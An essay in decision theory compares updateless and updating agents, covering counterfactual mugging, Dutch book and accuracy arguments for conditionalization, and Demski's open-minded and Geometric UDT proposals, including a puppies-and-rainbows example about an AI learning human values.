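This depends on an ambiguity in "caring about a world", and resolving it gives Dai a better answer than the one about lottery tickets. In his sense, caring about a world means giving weight to what happens there, good or bad. Someone who wants to live needs plenty of weight on the worlds where a bus might hit them. If they moved all their weight to worlds where they survive whatever they do, looking before crossing would score no better than not looking, so they would have no reason to look. Wishful weights therefore don't get anyone more of what they want, because an agent with such weights stops trying to prevent what it dreads.

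An agent could still have such weights. Suppose the doctor cared only about worlds where her patient is well. Treating would then be worth −20 whatever the test showed, so she would never treat anyone. If she had believed that illness was very rare, a colleague could show her the patients who turned out to be ill, and she would have to admit that she had been too optimistic. But if the weights express what she cares about, those patients don't show that she got any fact wrong. The colleague can only tell her that ill people matter, which is a serious moral criticism.

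The reader's own evidence, that wishing had never worked for him, has the same limit. He can conclude from it that his choices now affect only worlds where wishing has failed so far, but he could still put all his weight on those where it starts working tomorrow. A believer with a strange enough prior could also expect wishing to start working tomorrow, since that prediction fits the past too. But only the believer has an expectation that we can say is probably false.

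Dai's reply therefore relies on people having fairly definite concerns that they can't change by wishing. He thought preferences were open to argument, although arguments about them are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. One commenter asked how there could be arguments about preferences if all reasoning about what to do starts from them. Dai answered that he didn't know what many of his own preferences should be, and asked how he could find out except by listening to arguments. Another commenter reported that no argument had changed his preferences in twenty years. If Dai is right, people can be mistaken about their own weights, and wishful weights may be one such mistake. But this would make wishful thinking an error about oneself, and most people would say that a wishful thinker is wrong about the world.

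### Belief as an input to choice

The doctor treats her patient because she thinks he is as likely as not to be ill. She has this belief before she decides to treat him, and she can examine it before deciding. If a prior is only a set of numbers that fits her choices, it can't be her reason for making them.

The simplest form of this objection does not apply to Dai's design. The weights are in the program before it receives any input, and the program uses them to choose, just as it would use beliefs. The objection does apply to anyone who defines the weights as whatever numbers would make sense of an agent's behaviour.

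A harder version of the problem concerns the source of the doctor's 10 percent. She bases it on records in which one in ten patients like this one was ill. The records give her good reason to believe that he has a 10 percent chance of being ill, but they don't obviously give her a reason to care one-ninth as much about the worlds where he is ill as about those where he isn't. If she adjusts her concern to match the records, she is deriving it from a belief she already has.

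A commenter under Dai's post had a similar worry about coins. Heads had come up in about half of his own tosses, and he wondered whether accepting the caring reading would force him to give up the idea that such regularities mean anything.

He wouldn't, because a carer can treat the records as observations too. Before seeing any records, the doctor gave weight to worlds with every possible set of them and every possible rate of illness. Now that she has seen these records, her choices affect only the worlds that contain them. Among those worlds, she has always cared most about the orderly ones, where new patients fall ill at about the recorded rate. So her 10 percent comes from her earlier weights and the evidence, just as a believer's would. Both eventually reach weights that no evidence supports, which express the believer's assumption that the world is orderly or the carer's preference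 for orderly worlds.

This reconstruction is consistent, but it is a strange account of why a doctor trusts her records. She would say that they show what is likely to happen to her patient, not that she cares more about what happens to him in worlds where the future resembles the past. The carer can answer that this is how such a preference feels from the inside, as Dai suggested it might, but the doctor would give the same reasons for trusting the records if they were ordinary reasons for belief.

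### Judging a plan before the evidence

Philosophers also have direct arguments for updating. One of the best known uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

Suppose the doctor plans to be only 30 percent confident of illness after a positive test, instead of 50 percent. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her these bets:

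- Before the test, she pays $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient is ill, with her money back if the test is negative.
- Before the test, she also pays $3.60 for a ticket worth $20 if the test is positive.
- After a positive test, she sells the first ticket back for $30.

Each price is fair by the credences she has, or plans to have, when she accepts it. If the test is negative, she gets her $50 back and loses $3.60. If it is positive, she loses $20 on the first ticket and gains $16.40 on the second, so she again loses $3.60.

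The bookmaker has to know the doctor's plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person just because of the credences she picks after seeing the evidence, however she picks them. If the doctor had no plan and happened to end up at 70 percent after a positive test, she would sell the first ticket for $70 and earn $36.40 from the same bets. The argument therefore supports a norm about plans, which *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) calls Plan Conditionalization. Under this norm, if you know that you will learn exactly one of several propositions, you should plan to respond to learning each one you think possible by adopting your present credences conditional on it.

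An updateless doctor is safe from this bookmaker. The bets don't depend on predictions of what she would do, so her best policy is to sell the first ticket for no less than $50 after a positive test, as an updating doctor would. When payoffs do depend on such predictions, the updating agent can be the vulnerable one, as in Benja's version of the mugging with an entry fee.

The other leading defence uses accuracy in place of money. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, give the agent an epistemic utility function, which depends on its credences and on how the world actually is. (This is the same Greaves who reads quantum probabilities as amounts of concern.) They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. With squared error as the measure, the doctor's options before the test look like this:

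| Plan | Credence after positive | Credence after negative | Expected error, by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Settle on 30 percent after a positive test | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| Ignore the test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |

The main condition is that, under the measure of accuracy, anyone who holds a set of probabilities must expect it to be more accurate than any alternative. Plain distance from the truth fails this condition. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in illness expects an error of 0.18 from keeping it, but only 0.10 from dropping to zero, so they would want to abandon their opinion with no new evidence. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) supports the condition with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. You could learn that any given set of probabilities matches the objective chances, and then it would be wrong to hold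 any other.

The proof is otherwise Brown's, with accuracy in place of utility, and it assumes separability in the same way. It defines the accuracy of a rule in a world as the accuracy of the credences that the rule prescribes for the evidence received in that world. This leaves out cases where what the rule prescribes for one piece of evidence affects how accurate a person's beliefs are in a world where they receive different evidence. For example, an Omega might truthfully answer a hundred questions after heads, but only for someone who would have become certain of heads on seeing tails. Before the toss, a person who wanted only accurate beliefs might then do best to plan on believing something false after tails.

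Both defences judge a plan before the evidence arrives. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), by Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, later did the same without relying on the agent's prior to weigh outcomes. It argues that if an agent's starting credences and plans together break the rules of probability or conditionalization, some other combination is more accurate in every world. The argument also compares whole plans across all the worlds, including those the evidence will exclude.

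This is a problem for those who defend refusing to pay. If they object, as DiGiovanni does, to deciding from a standpoint they have left, they must also object to following an updating plan because it looked best before the evidence came in. Someone who accepts the earlier standpoint, and applies it to actions as well as beliefs, will conclude that they should pay.

Updateless agents can accept both defences. The accuracy argument even suits the version of their view that keeps a separate posterior, because by that argument they should plan to become certain of tails when they see tails. But it doesn't show that they should keep ranking policies by the prior after that, because it assumes the earlier standpoint without defending it.

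### Judging from after the evidence

An updating agent needs an argument that starts from its current situation, and Pettigrew defends one in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). He and Hannes Leitgeb had proposed it years before, but he had stopped accepting it for a time. The agent keeps its prior weights but adds up utilities only over the worlds that fit its evidence, without rescaling. If it values only accuracy, measured as described above, the credences with the highest total are those it would get by conditionalizing. If the utilities are instead amounts of money in the mugging, refusing has the higher total.

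J. Dmitri Gallow had raised two objections. First, the weights in such a sum don't add up to one, so the usual justifications for maximizing expected utility don't apply. Second, the argument doesn't explain why an agent that values only accuracy should ignore its accuracy in worlds that the evidence excludes. The natural answer is that those worlds don't fit the evidence, but this assumes the respect for evidence that the argument was supposed to explain.

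To meet the first objection, Pettigrew adapts work by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran on how to combine given credences and utilities. He relies mainly on two conditions. If one option is better than another in every world that fits the evidence, the agent should prefer it. If two options differ only in two equally probable worlds that fit the evidence, and each is better by the same amount in one of them, the agent should be indifferent between them. With three more technical conditions, these imply that the agent should rank options by the shortened sum.

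He answers the second objection by saying that an agent learns from evidence which worlds aren't actual, and that someone who values accuracy wants to be accurate in the actual world: "I care only about my accuracy at the world I inhabit". That is very plausible for beliefs. Nobody thinks a wrong diagnosis is better because it would have been right for a different patient. But if we extend the conditions from accuracy to money, we assume what is in dispute about Omega. Refusing is better in every world that fits the evidence, so an agent that doesn't care what happens in the other worlds should refuse. Someone who still cares about the heads world will reject the condition for that reason.

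In the comments, Gallow pointed out an odd consequence of Pettigrew's view. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts. You have evidence that they are in shaft A, but you haven't taken it in and still think the two shafts equally likely. Covering the right shaft saves all ten, covering the wrong one saves none, and covering neither saves nine. You should cover neither given your credences, but you should cover shaft A given your evidence. Pettigrew accepts that maximizing expected utility by your own credences is irrational in such a case.

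An updateless agent also has evidence and unchanged weights, but it avoids this mistake because it chooses a policy. "Cover whichever shaft the evidence points to" saves ten miners and "cover neither" saves nine, so it too covers shaft A.

In *Learning and Value Change*, Gallow (2019) argues that learning makes it rational to stop valuing accuracy in the excluded worlds, and that the change in belief is a response to this change in values. The standard view reverses this order, so that a person becomes certain of what she learns and therefore stops taking the excluded worlds into account. On Gallow's account, the doctor can keep her old weights of 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.81 after a positive test. But she now values her accuracy in the worlds with a negative test equally whatever she believes, so those terms cancel, and the most valuable credence in illness is 0.5. Dai's agent ignores the same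 worlds because its choice can't affect them.

So a philosopher defending ordinary updating describes learning as a change in what one values. The objection to the caring reading was that learning could never be such a change. His claim covers only the value of accurate beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that the $10,000 in the heads world stops mattering after the coin lands tails. Someone whose concern does narrow in that way could still cite it as a precedent.

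Much ordinary evidence doesn't exclude any world completely. If the doctor's test strip is blurred, she may come away only 70 percent sure that it was positive. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, the usual rule for such cases, she averages the credences she would have after a clear positive and a clear negative, weighted 70 to 30, which makes illness about 35 percent likely. *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes* (2025) extends Gallow's account to this kind of partial learning, using a new measure of accuracy. The measure doesn't meet the usual condition that people should expect their own probabilities, whatever they are, to be the most accurate. The paper argues that the measure doesn't allow badly motivated changes of belief, although it seems to at first.

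## When an updateless agent fails to learn, and proposed repairs

The updateless and updating doctors treat the same patients because the payoff in each world depends only on how they respond to the result they see there. If the prior also includes worlds where somebody rewards the doctor for what she would have done in other worlds, the proof that the two agree no longer applies. An updateless agent may then never act on what it has seen.

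### The same coin every week

Demski defends UDT against its critics but takes this problem seriously. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) starts with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 because its coin landed tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same offer on the same toss and says it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid out $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent gave up $100.

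Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much to it as the last, and that later money counts for slightly less than earlier money, so that the totals stay finite. Without the discount, fifty years of weekly visits would cost $260,000 after tails and bring in $26 million after heads. Under the prior, always paying has an expected value of $12.87 million, which is the original $4,950 times 2,600 weeks. An updateless agent that gives the coin even odds therefore never stops paying.

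Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first few weeks will feel like fools by the hundredth week. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, the same one every week, and asks whether the other value still seems just as real as time passes.

These examples did not persuade everyone. One commenter thought the weekly mugging was much like a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and it is hard to see why splitting the payment should matter. Another would always pay when the mugging depends on a coin flip but never when it depends on a digit, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent. Demski later agreed that the weekly mugging conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

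### Lizard worlds

Demski's other example doesn't depend on getting tired of Omega. People who say that an updateless agent pays usually give it a prior taken from the story, with even odds on the coin and nothing else important. Demski finds it more realistic to suppose that the agent has existed for some time and has learned enough to be confident that it is facing Omega. We can then conclude that it pays only if we assume that nothing else in its prior affects the choice.

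Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50 percent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy agrees with an updating decision theory. They make an exception for the policy's response to their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. The agent has lived on Earth all its life when Omega asks it for $100. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, the agent refuses.

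Even if Lizard World has a weight of only one in a million, a reward of about $4.95 billion has the same effect. The agent's certainty that it is on Earth doesn't prevent this, because the agent never uses that certainty to change the weights.

No-mega caused a similar problem, but it rewarded only people who would refuse Omega. The lizards reward a way of making decisions, and other imaginary beings could reward anything. Suppose the updateless doctor's prior gives a weight of 0.001 to a world where someone pays 10,000 to any doctor who would have ignored her tests on Earth and treated nobody. Treating patients who test positive is worth 7.2 on Earth, or about 7.19 after allowing for the other world's weight. Treating nobody is worth 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. So she sends home patients who test positive, even though no one in her hospital is predicting her choices.

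Such worlds are hard to keep out of the prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, since evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, and a broad prior will include some very strange worlds.

A commenter objected that there may be as many worlds where a given act is punished as worlds where it is rewarded, much as Metanomega could cancel out No-mega. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but still doubted that everything would cancel. He expected that unless someone had designed an agent's prior with this problem in mind, such alternatives would often influence the agent more than what it knew about its own world.

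Another commenter asked why this is a problem for UDT in particular. An ordinary Bayesian might start out nearly certain that God never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. That person would avoid apples all their life. The commenter suggested that the remedy in both cases is a reasonable prior, which gives such gods and lizards very little weight.

Demski answered that updating agents have several defences that updateless agents lack. A hypothesis about heaven comes with predictions about what the agent will see, so evidence can count against it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses will usually either make those predictions sensible or penalize the hypothesis for its complexity. Someone can also correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. None of this removes the lizards. Their influence depends on their original weight, which evidence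 and correction leave alone, and a preference for simplicity doesn't obviously rule them out. (He thinks bounded utilities might help, since lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds might have little reward to spare for behaviour on Earth. But they could also give the whole reward only to those who update everywhere.)

His answer is weaker against the commenter's own example. Life would look the same with a God who never intervenes until after death as with no God, so evidence won't make an updating agent eat apples either. The two kinds of agent differ over strange worlds that evidence can exclude, which stop influencing an updating agent as it learns but continue to influence an updateless one.

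If the weights measure concern, it is also less clear that the agent has made a mistake. An agent that gave Lizard World half its concern, and still does, gets what it wants by pleasing the lizards. Most people would say they don't care about Lizard World at all, in which case its weight should have been near zero from the start. This supports the commenter's suggestion that the prior is at fault. But nobody knows how to write down a prior that leaves out every world people don't care about and is still broad enough to learn from.

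### Using old beliefs

An agent could compromise by updating late. Let P0 be its original prior, and let Pn be the beliefs it would hold after updating on everything it had seen by week n. Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent in week t chooses the best policy according to an earlier set of beliefs, Pf(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The agent therefore takes every observation into account eventually, though perhaps only after a long delay.

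For example, let f(t) be t/10, rounded down, and suppose an agent learns in week 1 that Omega's coin landed tails. The agent uses its original prior for the first nine weeks and pays Omega $900 in total. In week 10 it starts using its beliefs from week 1, which give heads no weight, and stops paying.

If Omega tosses a new coin every week instead, the same agent keeps paying. In week 100 it uses its beliefs from week 10. By then it had seen Omega keep its word several times, but it didn't know how the hundredth coin would land, which is the one fact that would make it refuse. Paying is therefore still worth $4,950 by those beliefs. The lizards also stop influencing the agent once the beliefs it uses are recent enough to include the fact that it is on Earth.

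Before the first toss, however, paying nine times and then stopping is worth only $44,550 (9 × $4,950), while paying for fifty years is worth $12.87 million. So the agent would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who says that UDT departs from the best action in the agent's own situation only for a good reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good one. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and the definition is loose enough to allow f(t) = t, which is ordinary updating.

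He also considers keeping UDT as it is and restricting the prior. Under a condition he calls Learning-UDT, for every n there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pn. This includes P0, so in the long run the agent's decisions must be best by both its original prior and all its later beliefs. This is impossible in the endless mugging on one coin, because paying is best by P0 and refusing is best by P1. The condition can hold only if the agent's prior limits how much its choices in one world can affect other worlds.

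A related idea in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a set of notes on a revised version of UDT, is to separate an act's effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches. The last two are measured in a way that lets an agent treat them as rare and allow them a limited budget. A being that rewarded the agent for every choice the agent ever makes would presumably exceed that budget.

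Demski's critic objects that Omega and the lizards may have as much influence as they like, so an agent that assumes their influence is limited is deluding itself. Demski compares this assumption to one that learning theorists already make, that the world contains no deadly traps. Everyone knows that some exist, but an agent that might die from any experiment cannot explore safely. The comparison explains why a theorist would want the assumption, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to believe it.

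Demski leaves open the question of when UDT and learning are compatible. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning, was more optimistic in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). She said that infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one, basically solves counterfactual mugging and the other problems that motivated UDT.

### Revising the prior

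Another repair lets the agent change its mind about which prior it should have had. Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that have overlooked some possibilities. They worry that advanced AI systems may rush to commit before their rivals do, and so fix their policies before thinking of important possibilities.

Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The opponent moves first, but predicts perfectly how the other driver will respond. If the other driver would keep going whatever she sees, the opponent swerves and she gets 0, her best result. If she would swerve on seeing the opponent keep going, the opponent keeps going and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. An updateless driver therefore decides always to keep going.

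But some opponents may be crazy and keep going whatever she would do. If her prior gives them a probability of c, never swerving is worth −10c, while swerving whenever the opponent keeps going is worth −1. She should swerve if c is above 0.1.

Now suppose she has never thought of crazy opponents. She has decided to keep going, and she sees her opponent do the same, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her only then that some opponents are crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea, keeps going and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of the possibility, and follows the best available policy under that prior. If she decides she should have given crazy opponents a probability of one half, keeping going is worth −5, so she swerves.

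This differs from ordinary updating. If she decides she should have assigned crazy opponents a probability of only 5 percent, keeping going is worth −0.5, which is better than −1. She then drives into a crash she can see coming, because being ready to do so would have made most opponents swerve.

An open-minded driver can be exploited. A sane opponent who knows that she will think of crazy drivers and swerve can keep going on purpose, leaving her with −1 where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a second version that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would let someone take advantage. This version is safe from sane opponents but crashes into crazy ones, and Macé and colleagues prefer the first.

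These proposals leave open how an agent should choose its new prior. Under one popular rule, the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about, but critics have pointed out that a new idea can also be evidence about those possibilities.

None of this stops an agent from paying Omega every week on the same coin, because the agent knew from the beginning that the coin could land either way. Lizard World is a better candidate for repair. According to a comment on Demski's essay from one of the people behind the original proposal, an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on how anyone should set one, and might decide that it should never have given the lizards half its weight.

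Demski goes further and argues that people should treat the right prior as something to learn about. Suppose we know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI, so we only have to choose its prior. The AI will make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in if the prior is too broad, and refuse bargains we would want it to accept if the prior includes too much knowledge. His critic says we should give it our own prior, but we can't write that down. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and an AI with even odds on them would do something catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. We would then want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and act on it. Demski thinks the same advice applies to us, since we don't know exactly what our own prior is.

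The critic also argues that an agent has to trust its own prior, because no other prior it can write down looks more accurate to it. Demski answers that this is true only of alternatives the agent knows in detail. You can think a better-informed friend's beliefs are more accurate than yours without knowing what they are.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an encyclopedia entry that Demski last edited in 2026, describes the general aim as letting an agent change some probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The hard part is deciding which changes to allow. For example, an agent that sees tails and concludes that it should never have given heads any weight has in effect updated on the coin flip.

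A commenter on Demski's essay thought that no general rule could determine when an agent should update. An agent that updates on something loses whatever it would have gained in other worlds by not updating, but if it doesn't update, it may be stuck with a bad prior forever. Demski replied that the agent could pay on some occasions and refuse on others to get some of both benefits. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the agent still faces the same choice on each occasion. The two points are compatible, since Demski's mixture may be a good compromise even though an agent still needs some principle for deciding when to pay.

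### Puppies and rainbows

Demski proposes a repair in *Geometric UDT*, a November 2025 post where he also restates the problem. Someone might think that a superintelligent machine should be updateless, and that it will have to learn human values because nobody can write them down in advance. The problem is whether a machine that never updates can learn anyone's values.

In his example, people are about to build such a machine and have worked out that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. In the puppy world, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 and rainbows are worth nothing. In the rainbow world, filling it with rainbows is worth 100, because they are easier to make, and puppies are worth nothing. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine can tell which world it is in.

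The middle column of the table shows each policy's expected value under the prior. With these ordinary values, the best policy is to look and then make whatever humans value. The problem is separable, so an updateless machine learns as well as an updating one.

| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
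| Make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world | 0 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |
| Make puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

The last column shows what happens if the values are nosy, meaning that they give weight to what happens in worlds other than the one in which they are correct. If humans really value puppies, puppies in the rainbow world now count as much as puppies in the puppy world, and the same goes for rainbows. The machine does best by the prior if it always makes rainbows, so it makes them even when it can see that it is surrounded by people who love puppies.

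A utility function normally scores only the agent's own world, but it can also cover another world because, as Demski points out, one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or a utility function might give weight to abstract mathematical structures, which include close descriptions of both worlds. A person who cares what happens in the Game of Life (a mathematical system of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) even when no computer is running it already has values of this kind.

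Ordinary values can have the same effect if other worlds influence this one. If Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world depending on what it finds, a puppy lover has a practical reason to want puppies in both. Counterfactual mugging works the same way, with money instead of puppies.

In an earlier discussion, a commenter dismissed nosy values as irrational, comparing them to the attitude of someone who thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, then adds that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. Someone replied that such attitudes aren't so strange. If you learned of a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good, you might reasonably hope that a stray cosmic ray would change their minds. Another commenter, writing under *Geometric UDT*, made a similar point about values that aren't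 nosy. Demski had suggested calling these "nice neighbors", and the commenter objected that a neighbour who doesn't care if everyone around them is being tortured isn't very nice.

Demski doesn't want to solve the problem by giving nosy values a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy, and a machine that had ruled this out could never learn otherwise.

### A bargain between hypotheses

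Demski's solution is to choose a policy as if the hypotheses were parties to a bargain. He first divides the prior into hypotheses, here "humans value puppies" and "humans value rainbows", and then chooses a fallback policy that applies if bargaining fails. He uses the policy of an updating agent as the fallback, so that a hypothesis has more control in worlds where the evidence supports it.

The third step uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains over the fall-back. If b is the fall-back policy, *Geometric UDT* ranks any other policy π by

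G(π) = the product, over all hypotheses H, of [EU(π given H) − EU(b given H)]

where EU(π given H) is the expected utility of π if H is true. (In another version, he raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how one divides up the prior.)

A commenter noticed that multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so an agent using the formula could choose a policy that is worse than the fall-back under both hypotheses. To avoid this, the agent should consider only policies that are at least as good as the fall-back under every hypothesis.

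In the nosy example, the fallback policy is to make puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world. It is worth 90 if puppies are right and 100 if rainbows are. The other policies compare with it as follows:

| Policy | Gain if puppies are right | Gain if rainbows are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 180 − 90 = +90 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 − 90 = −90 | 200 − 100 = +100 |
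| Make the opposite thing in each world | 90 − 90 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |

Dividing a world between puppies and rainbows doesn't help. Let s be the total share of the two worlds that goes to puppies, so s is 2 if they fill both. The policy is then worth 90s if puppies are right and 100 × (2 − s) if rainbows are. The fall-back has s = 1, and any change that raises one of these values lowers the other, so no trade is possible and the machine is left with the fall-back. By the prior, this is worth 95, which is 5 less than always making rainbows, but puppy lovers no longer end up with nothing.

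(The rule is also indifferent between the fall-back and making the opposite thing in each world. If people care even slightly more about their own world, the second policy is worse by either hypothesis, and the ban on losses excludes it.)

A trade is possible only if the two worlds differ in what they are good for. Suppose puppies are worth 90 if made in the puppy world and 180 if made in the rainbow world, while rainbows are worth 200 in the puppy world and 100 in the rainbow world. The fall-back is still worth 90 if puppies are right and 100 if rainbows are. If the machine swaps, making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, the result is worth 180 if puppies are right and 200 if rainbows are. Both figures are double those of the fall-back, and the product of the gains is 90 × 100 = 9,000, so the machine should swap.

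Plain UDT would swap here too, since swapping is worth 190 by the prior and always making rainbows is worth only 150. The two theories disagree if the rainbow figures are ten times as large, 2,000 and 1,000. Always making rainbows is then worth 1,500 by the prior and swapping only 1,090, so plain UDT would never make puppies. Multiplying all the rainbow gains by ten multiplies every policy's Nash product by ten, which doesn't change the policies' order, so Geometric UDT still recommends swapping.

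Demski points out that the chosen policy can be described as maximizing expected utility under a prior other than the one the agent started with. In the last example, swapping is best for anyone who gives puppies a probability between about 85 and 96 percent. He calls such weights a fair prior and the original even odds the honest prior. On this account, the weights an agent uses to choose its policy depend partly on what it takes to prevent any hypothesis from losing everything, so they needn't match how likely the agent ever thought each hypothesis was.

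### Where the bargain fails

Demski's main worry is about hypotheses that are exact opposites. Suppose we add two more to the last example, one on which blue paint is good and another on which it is equally bad. Anything better than the fall-back according to one of these is worse according to the other, so a deal that makes neither worse off must leave both unchanged. Swapping then has gains of 90, 1,000, 0 and 0, and their product is zero, the same as for the fall-back. The rule therefore ranks the two equally, although swapping is much better for puppies and rainbows and no worse for the other two hypotheses.

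In reply to a commenter, Demski confirmed that one such pair spoils the whole bargain. Raising the gains to powers doesn't help, because a gain of zero stays zero. The problem gets worse if the hypotheses are so varied that each has an exact opposite, since then no policy can improve on another for all of them. Demski expects this to happen often with values that a machine has learned from data. He suggests that the agent might bargain only within a winning coalition, a set of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans really value, but he doesn't say how the agent would identify one.

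Another commenter thought nothing needed repair, because if both hypotheses are nosy, it doesn't matter which world the machine is in and it has no reason to find out. It should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make.

Demski answered that it depends on what the even odds mean. If people care equally about puppies and rainbows, he agreed that the machine should make only rainbows. If they care about just one of them and don't know which, he thought Geometric UDT was better by their true values either way. The commenter replied that making both hypotheses nosy brings back the first case.

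The figures don't fully support Demski. If puppies are right, his machine achieves 90 and an all-rainbow machine achieves nothing. If rainbows are right, his achieves 100 and the all-rainbow machine achieves 200. His proposal is therefore certain to do at least as well by their true values only when compared with the updating fall-back. Compared with the all-rainbow machine, it scores 5 points less on average but avoids a result that would be worthless under a hypothesis with half the prior probability. Someone who judges policies only by their average has no reason to accept that loss, but someone who thinks that one hypothesis is simply true, and that the machine can find out which, may think it worthwhile.

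A third commenter suggested the simpler fix of giving the machine different preferences, so that it would prefer its own output to match what it has learned about the people around it and wouldn't try to make the whole collection of worlds match. That would restore learning in the puppy world, but the machine would lack nosy values even if the people who built it had them.

### Omega's coin as a moral question

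Demski had already applied bargaining to counterfactual mugging in 2024. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega comes five times, using the same coin flip each time. He chose the number of payments that maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds, one for each result of the flip.

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
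| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, although by the original prior every payment is worth $4,950. This matches the feeling that one should make some sacrifice, but not an unlimited one, for the heads world. But the result depends on taking $0 as the fall-back in both worlds. If the fall-back is what an updating agent would have, $500 in both worlds, any payment is a loss in the tails world, and the agent never pays. Demski acknowledges that the tails world gains nothing from such a deal, and that paying would have to be part of some larger bargain.

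Under Geometric UDT, the agent's answer to Omega depends on whether heads and tails count as separate parties. In his later work on what counts as a fair decision problem, Demski suggests that this depends on what the agent is unsure it cares about. He groups possible worlds by the agent's moral uncertainty and requires only that no other policy be better for some groups and worse for none.

If all the worlds are in one group, the agent is certain of what it values, and the result is ordinary UDT. The agent then pays in the mugging, because paying gains the group $4,950 on average. But an agent might want good things to happen only in the real world. Which outcomes matter to it then depends partly on how the coin landed, so heads and tails belong in different groups. Paying gains $10,000 for one group and loses $100 for the other. Neither policy is better for both groups, so Demski's condition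 allows the agent to refuse, and the bargain requires it to refuse when the updating policy is the fall-back.

He describes full updating as the extreme case in which every fact is a moral fact. An updating agent that follows CDT doesn't exactly match this case. In the symmetric mugging, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, paying leaves the agent $9,900 better off in both groups. A CDT agent still refuses, but under Demski's condition even an agent that keeps heads and tails separate has to pay.

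Calling the result of a coin toss a moral fact is less strange if the agent's weights measure how much it cares about each world. Before the toss, an agent that cares only about the real world doesn't know whether the $10,000 or the $100 will matter to it. If it sees tails, it learns that the $100 will. Demski says he hasn't completely worked out this picture and isn't certain of the details. The picture also doesn't specify how an agent should divide up the worlds, and an agent that still cares about the heads world after seeing tails will put both worlds in one group and pay.
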